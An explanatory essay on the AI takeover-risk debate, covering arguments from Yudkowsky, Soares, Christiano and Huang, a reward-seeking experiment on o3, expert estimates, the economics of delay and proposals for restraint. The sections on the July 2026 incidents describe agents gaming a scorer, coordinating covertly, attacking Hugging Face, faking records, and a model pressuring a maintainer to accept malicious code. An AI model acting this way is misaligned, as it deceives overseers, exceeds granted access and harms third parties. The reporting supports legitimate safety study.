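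The pair have since defended and clarified the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" does not mean dull or predictable, and compares their view with "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI progress escapes human control within a few years. In November 2025 the pair and the AI 2027 team published "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" in the magazine Asterisk. Both groups accepted that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. This is a large concession by the pair, because it means that much of their reassurance depends on such systems being a long way off.

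### From Yudkowsky and Soares to Christiano

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They say that a model's aims come out of training rather than being written by engineers, and that nobody can read them in the weights. They also say that training on hard tasks favours systems that keep going when something blocks them, so a successful system will behave as if it wants to succeed.

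An AI system may end up pursuing something quite different from what its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. In the same way, an AI system trained to be helpful might pursue something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. A superintelligence with such aims would have reasons to stop people from switching it off and to take resources they need to live.

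Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody would get a second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a method that controls weak AI gets its first real test when the AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

Evolution is an imperfect comparison because no one inspected its results, whereas developers can test and retrain a model. Today's models also learn from a vast amount of human writing and mostly do what people ask. An AI system with slightly wrong aims might be a nuisance rather than a lethal threat. The argument is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it makes catastrophe nearly certain only if every step holds, and the step from imperfect aims to fatal ones is the least secure.

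Christiano is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares but expects the danger sooner. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and he believes the survivors would lose the power to govern themselves. He expects slower development to reduce the risk but still leave it very high.

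He worries mainly that training rewards a model for high scores, which is different from making it want to help. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the same event, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

### Why Huang and Trump dismiss the alarm

Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang regards safety as a legitimate concern but mainly an engineering problem, and thinks companies should answer to existing laws before anyone writes new ones. He suspects that executives who warn of disaster really want relief from the laws that already apply to them.

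Days later he attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). He also argued that such talk frightens young people away from college and that the forecasters' track record is "horrible".

Huang is right that nobody can calculate this probability from past cases. Hinton himself has called estimates like his a "wild guess", and Huang's figure of zero is a guess for the same reason. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) notes that Huang had earlier said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, which is close to what advocates of pacing want.

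The lack of an AI takeover so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of takeover is equally likely to be 10% or zero. A year without a takeover is likely either way, so it should lower the probability that the risk is 10% only from 50% to 47%. Even five such years would lower it only to 37%.

President Trump goes further than Huang and calls the risks a "hoax". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. He thinks existing criminal and civil law can deal with any problems. In NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he blames the warnings on "negative forces" that he says predict things that won't happen. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also does not want America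 to lose its lead over China.

The lead over China is a real reason not to slow down, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the systems are. Existing law would help prevent ordinary harms, because the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. It would do much less to prevent a disaster that cost more than any company could pay, or one that left no courts to hear the case. A president can stop a dangerous system only if someone notices the danger in time.

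### Does training give AI systems aims of their own?

Until recently, people mostly argued about this question from theory. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test part of it. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

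To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then got coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
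|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training therefore made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose across 14 other coding tests, though unevenly. All the versions came from one training run without safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave better.

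Yudkowsky and Soares would probably see this as confirmation that developers don't get the aims they train for. Someone who thinks the risk is manageable can answer that the model did what training had rewarded, so developers need better graders. They can add that aiming for a high score is very different from aiming to rule the world. Højmark and colleagues explain why better graders may not be enough. A model that seeks the grader's approval will also do well on safety tests. Training it to stop misbehaving may only teach it what the tests check, and nobody knows what it will do when it isn't being graded.

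The experiment is good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that models form long-term plans against people.

### How fast will AI improve AI?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", thinks the limits on AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will not matter for long. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement that will produce models far beyond today's.

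Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI could be doing all AI research by 2030 or 2031, and that four or five years of progress could then happen in one year (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026). He argues that AI research is well suited to automation because results are easy to check. If a change to the training code produces a model with better scores, the AI system that proposed the change can learn from the success without waiting for a person to judge it.

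When AI systems are used to improve AI, progress speeds up only if the work gets harder more slowly than the research workforce grows. If AI systems do all the research and take a year to double their efficiency, they can then do twice as much research each month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. But if each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

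Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because no laboratory has yet run its research without people. Experiments need chips, and a larger workforce of AI researchers may spend much of its time waiting for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need to learn from real use to slow progress too. An AI system can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a new way of running a hospital saves lives.

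Christiano thinks AI will soon speed up its own progress, Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. A few days after the lectures, he gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" of arriving within a year unless the industry slows, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He based this partly on the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results are impressive, but proofs are unusually easy to check, so they are better evidence of how fast AI might improve its own code than of how fast it could master work with slow or unclear results.

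A fast loop would also make the other dangers worse. If five years of progress happened in one, researchers who would otherwise have had a year to find and fix a flaw would have about ten weeks.

### Small failures: the incidents of July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks had been made impossible by mistake. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

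On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents could cheat on any task by working out its hidden code, without breaking into anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained this way. So they divided up the work of deceiving the scorer. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked their own tasks to gather information for the group.

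About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the simple cheat would have succeeded.

The agents' reasoning recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon took part. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, though METR saw only small trials of this, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer, not people. (METR also explains that the agents entered a system that a customer had rented from Modal, without breaching Modal's own infrastructure.)

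METR's researchers had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI tools, which often made mistakes. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. They also did not study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

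AISI also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, while it was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had open access to the internet, and some safety filters were off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the two models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

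These tasks also had no apparent solution, because the testers had set them up wrongly. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as explaining that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions not to deceive people.

AISI replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, and published its analysis on 23 October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but AISI found that they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or just better at recognising tests.

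People who think the risk is manageable can find much reassurance in both incidents. The agents were trying to pass tests, and there was no sign that they were trying to take over anything. Faulty tasks and loose security made the attacks possible, and engineers can fix both. The failures did limited damage and led to public investigations, which are also how people learned to make aeroplanes safe.

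Christiano thinks events like these are roughly what one would expect shortly before a disaster. He said that Mythos 5 "ran into humans as an obstacle" and looked for ways to deceive them. The agents in both incidents could identify the right course of action but did something else, so teaching a model ethics may not be enough to make it behave well.

The incidents support the view that small failures come before large ones, but give less support to the hope that companies will act on the small ones in time. METR says OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The attacks also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument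 that people can control AI by limiting its access, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them.

### Can people undo their mistakes?

Hugging Face recovered from the attack within weeks. After it cut the agents off on 13 July, it and OpenAI could study what had gone wrong. People can stop and recover from most failures of technology in this way. For example, a hospital can switch off a program that gives bad diagnoses and go back to the old method. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy of resilience depends on people having time to make such corrections.

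People could not recover from a takeover, because by Christiano's definition they would no longer be able to stop the AI systems. The two sides therefore disagree about how a failure of the first kind might become permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen suddenly, because a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system would first need to accumulate access and resources, which would give people many chances to notice.

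Each side can cite the July incidents. The agents left a long trail of messages, but hundreds of them coordinated for days before anyone stopped them, and a more capable group might leave less evidence.

Christiano worries that the laboratories are improving their training algorithms before they can protect them from theft. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If the laboratories later slowed down for safety, a thief could use the stolen methods to race ahead. Christiano wants them to stop improving the algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

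Restrictions can also be hard to undo. A government that takes emergency control of AI may not give it back, and the handful of companies it licenses would lobby to keep their privileges. But citizens can still campaign against a bad law, whereas they could do nothing about an AI takeover. This difference is a good reason to accept some risk of too much caution, as long as the chance of takeover is more than tiny.

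### What do experts estimate?

In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, roughly half of them experts and the rest superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They spent four months trying to persuade one another, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains. Even so, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

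The more recent figures come from individuals, most of whom work on AI risk and may have chosen that work because they thought the danger was high. David Dalrymple, for example, spent years on mathematical methods for guaranteeing that AI is safe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that his estimate of the probability of doom has fallen to 5%.

| Who | Date | Event | Estimate |
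|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (median) | Late 2023 | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 5–10% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Christiano, in Longterm Wiki | 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Dalrymple | July 2026 | "Doom" | 5% |
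| Greenblatt | August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover by 2040 | 35–40% |
| Hinton | August 2026 | Societal collapse | 10–20% |
| Huang | September 2026 | End of the world by 2030 | 0% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

These numbers measure different things. A takeover might leave most people alive, so a high estimate for takeover and a low one for extinction can both be right. For his figure of 50%, Christiano also assumes that developers go as fast as they can.

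Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover can differ greatly even between people with moderate views on each step leading to it. Suppose a takeover requires four things: training gives AI systems dangerous aims, they improve too fast for people to keep up, companies fail to act on the early warnings, and nobody can reverse the result. Someone who considers each of these 80% likely, given the ones before it, gets a 41% chance of takeover. Someone who considers each 20% likely gets 0.16%, about 250 times lower.

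### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

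Forecasters had done better the year before. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The large miss in that survey was on hacking, one of the abilities that matter most for safety, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So forecasters do not always underestimate AI, but they seem to have missed the speed-up of 2026.

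These errors weaken any argument for safety that depends on slow progress. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, for example, probably reflected their belief that powerful AI was far away. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They should now raise their estimates of the risk by some amount.

But a forecast of test scores covers only one of the four questions. A model's score on FrontierMath can't show what aims it acquired in training, or whether its developers will respond to a warning. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link in the tournament's early results between how accurate participants had been in the short run and how much long-run risk they expected.

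Experts who watched the same progress have also changed their minds in opposite directions. Christiano once put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, but now puts it at about 50% within three years if development continues at full speed. Dalrymple became less worried, even though he had given up on global coordination, because he now hopes that well-aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of what is good and cooperate to defend them. Faster progress makes it more urgent to test that hope, since AI systems with bad aims could also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

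## How much risk is faster progress worth?

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths, because advanced AI might cure diseases that now kill people. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 31 million more deaths, or 0.38% of the people now alive.

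If only lives count, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.38 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%.

A cut of that size is harder to achieve if the risk is already small. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction at 3%, so a year's delay would have to remove about an eighth of the risk. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so the delay would have to remove all of it.

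The break-even figure also changes with what people count and how much they expect from AI:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.75 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.08 |
| AI prevents half of deaths, and each person saved lives 10 more years | 0.09 |
| AI prevents half of deaths, and 100 future people count for each person alive | 0.004 |

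The fourth row counts years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary cure might give each of them another ten years. If everyone died, the average person would lose about 40 years, so each death during the delay counts only a quarter as much. But if AI could make old people young again, those who died during the delay would lose as many years as anybody else, and the figure would return to 0.38.

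Counting future generations lowers the figure much further, because universal death would also prevent everybody who might have been born later.

The benefit of faster progress is also in doubt. Delaying frontier AI by a year would not necessarily delay every cure by a year. If existing models already generate more candidate drugs than hospitals can test, a better model would save few extra lives at first. But advanced AI might help prevent wars and pandemics as well as disease, which would make delay more harmful.

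### How much danger is wealth worth?

The break-even calculation leaves out money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, so after *T* years it has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). Each year also carries a risk *d* of extinction, so the chance of surviving all *T* years is e^(−*dT*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes the survivors then consume *c* every year for ever.

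Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. The society should choose *T* to make e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Running the AI a little longer adds utility at the rate *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the gain from one more unit of consumption. It also loses utility at the rate *d* × *u*(*c*), through the risk of extinction. The society should stop when the gain equals the loss:

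*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, the right side is 10, and the society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

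The time this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The left side is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c*/*c*₀, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

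When the coefficient is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. The left side is then 7*c*/*c*₀ − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The society should stop after about 4.5 years, by which time it has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

If *d* is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5. The value of a year of life is already higher than that, so the society should never start, whichever coefficient it uses. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so nobody can use his results to decide how long to run a real AI. But the results show that if two people disagree slightly about the yearly risk, one might run the AI for 40 years while the other would switch it off today.

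Economists usually put the coefficient above 1, which favours caution. With a coefficient of 2, an average American life today has a utility of 6 on Jones's scale, and a life of unlimited consumption has a utility of 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. In a fuller version of the model, the limit is about 7%, because people would get richer even without AI.

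### Why longer lives change the result

The fuller version treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones then works out the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI makes people richer | AI makes people richer and halves the death rate |
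|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the limit so much because extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. A person's second century could be as good as the first, whereas a tenth car adds little to anyone's life.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, it lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also lengthens lives, it can raise the acceptable risk, because future people benefit too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. Someone who simply adds up everyone's well-being would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

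The argument for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. This weakens it, because nobody has shown that any AI could double human lifespans. Less powerful AI might also deliver some of the medical gains without the same danger.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they consider scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in society. They find that if society can't eliminate the risk of extinction, it may do better not to develop such AI at all. The gains could outweigh the risk only if well-being can rise without limit as people consume more, as it does in Jones's model when the coefficient is 1. Even then, they think society should be willing to spend heavily on reducing the risk.

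### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Jones compares a dangerous AI with a safe life without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that a world without further progress is dangerous too, because it already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a period of dangerous technology before it develops good enough defences, and that the risk of extinction during this period is 0.1% a year. If the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. A society that stopped halfway would face 0.1% a year indefinitely, or about 63% over a thousand years. If technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe will eventually happen whatever the pace of progress.

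Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, for the same reason that the value of a year of life rises in Jones's model. Risk could then rise before falling, as some pollution has in countries that grew rich. In their simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

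These arguments work best for state risk, which comes from living with a dangerous technology, rather than transition risk, which comes from introducing a new one. If each invention is a separate gamble, like a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, inventing faster makes the gambles happen sooner without changing the total risk, while stopping avoids the remaining ones. If haste makes people careless, inventing faster increases the total risk. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may be high. But in the 2024 version, they accept that faster growth can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself adds to the danger.

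An AI takeover is largely a transition risk, because the main danger comes from building a more capable system than anyone has built before. Getting through the transition quickly would do little to reduce that danger.

The argument is also about speeding up technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology advances faster while protective measures improve at their old pace, and long-term survival becomes impossible. Someone could accept their argument and still want faster work on vaccines and AI safety but slower work on frontier models.

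Growing richer may not make countries safer if they fear one another. A commenter in a forum discussion of the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that the fear of being conquered can drive governments to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer during the Cold War while building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

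### Bostrom's case for safety and his case for speed

Bostrom has argued for both caution and haste, depending on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future that extinction would destroy. If humanity could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

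The same essay reaches a different answer for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. That person must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the technology arrives, and has much more reason to hurry.

Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this second view and sets future generations aside. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it with a risk *x* of killing everybody would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

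These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait while researchers make the system safer, the best delay depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for someone who values all future years equally:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
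|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(A yearly fall of 10% means that the risk drops by a tenth of its current level, for example from 20% to 18%.)

Many of these delays are probably too short. Bostrom turns the 40 years people have left into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, over three times the real rate of 0.75%, which makes waiting look deadlier than it is. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the real death rate gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct delay is somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years long.

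Bostrom also expects safety to improve fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from guesses about a future one. A delay would therefore do the most good at that point. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk started at 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely.

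That advice depends on developers being able to stop in time and to contain a finished superintelligence while they study it. OpenAI's agents, which were far less capable than a superintelligence, got out of a test environment in July 2026. Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy on their own, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, a pause called too early might make people unwilling to pause later.

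### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it?

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to have an operation, but with superintelligence, a few companies and governments would decide for more than eight billion people, most of whom have had no say. A delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, above all those who are dying now. Governments can help some of them in other ways, such as paying for more medical research, whereas if everyone died, there would be nobody left to compensate.

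People would not all benefit equally, either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people in return for growth. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching the people who need them. If new treatments stayed expensive for decades, a farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction as an executive in California and get much less in return.

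The people who build AI may also accept more risk than the public should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. An executive who expects profit or fame from a launch has a further reason to hurry.

Many people care about more than how long they will live. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from faster progress than most people. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65.

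Counting deaths leaves out other losses as well. In Jones's model, the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, though he acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count as no loss in the break-even sum.

### Does delay buy safety?

The value of a delay depends most on how much safer researchers can make AI in the extra time. Jones left this out of his main calculations. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) added it to his model and, after an error in the code was corrected, found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

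*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers finished that work before the danger began, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%. That drop of about 36 percentage points is almost a hundred times the 0.38 points needed to justify the delay.

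But the 36% was not measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same rate of progress, derives it from a judgement about risk. Nobody has good data on how much a year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

People who think the danger is high don't need precise data. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a year of research breaks even if it reduces the later danger by just over 1%. If the chance is 1%, the research has to reduce the danger by more than a third, which is much harder to count on.

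*Agreements Have a Clock* places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of full-speed development. A pause just before those months could still reduce most of the danger, and researchers would have stronger models to study than they have now. But the right moment would be easy to miss, since nobody knows in advance when those months will begin.

A pause also carries safety risks. Criminals can keep misusing existing models while researchers work, and this state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays at one level of capability. The danger of moving to the next level depends on the size of the step, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* explains, and waiting does not make the step smaller. A laboratory that spent a year waiting without learning how to control its next model would still face the same danger.

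## What do advocates of restraint propose?

A slowdown makes AI safer only if people use the time well. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three factors in safe development, alongside progress in safety research and accurate evaluation of risk. Proposals for restraint range from a two-week wait to a treaty that governments could enforce with military action.

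### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, and they wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one.

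No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own, xAI, that July. Governments did start to act. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and days later Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state laws kept the 10^26 threshold.

The same institute published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. The signatories were unusually varied, but the statement did not name an authority to decide when AI had become safe enough. The United States did not adopt a ban, and ten months after the statement, Zuckerberg published his plan to give everyone a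 superintelligence.

### A treaty to stop the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to declare it and have it monitored. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 operations, so people could not easily use a smaller cluster to break the limit in secret. Inspectors would check how the larger clusters were used, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, in extreme cases,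 force against AI facilities.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The compute limit depends on this ban, because if algorithms keep getting six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in about two and a half years. But the ban is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because governments would have to watch researchers as well as hardware.

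MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Even governments that signed it might cheat.

### What the pacing letter asks for

The laboratory employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask anyone to stop. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their premise that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The tools would presumably include ways to measure how fast AI is improving and to check how rivals are using their chips.

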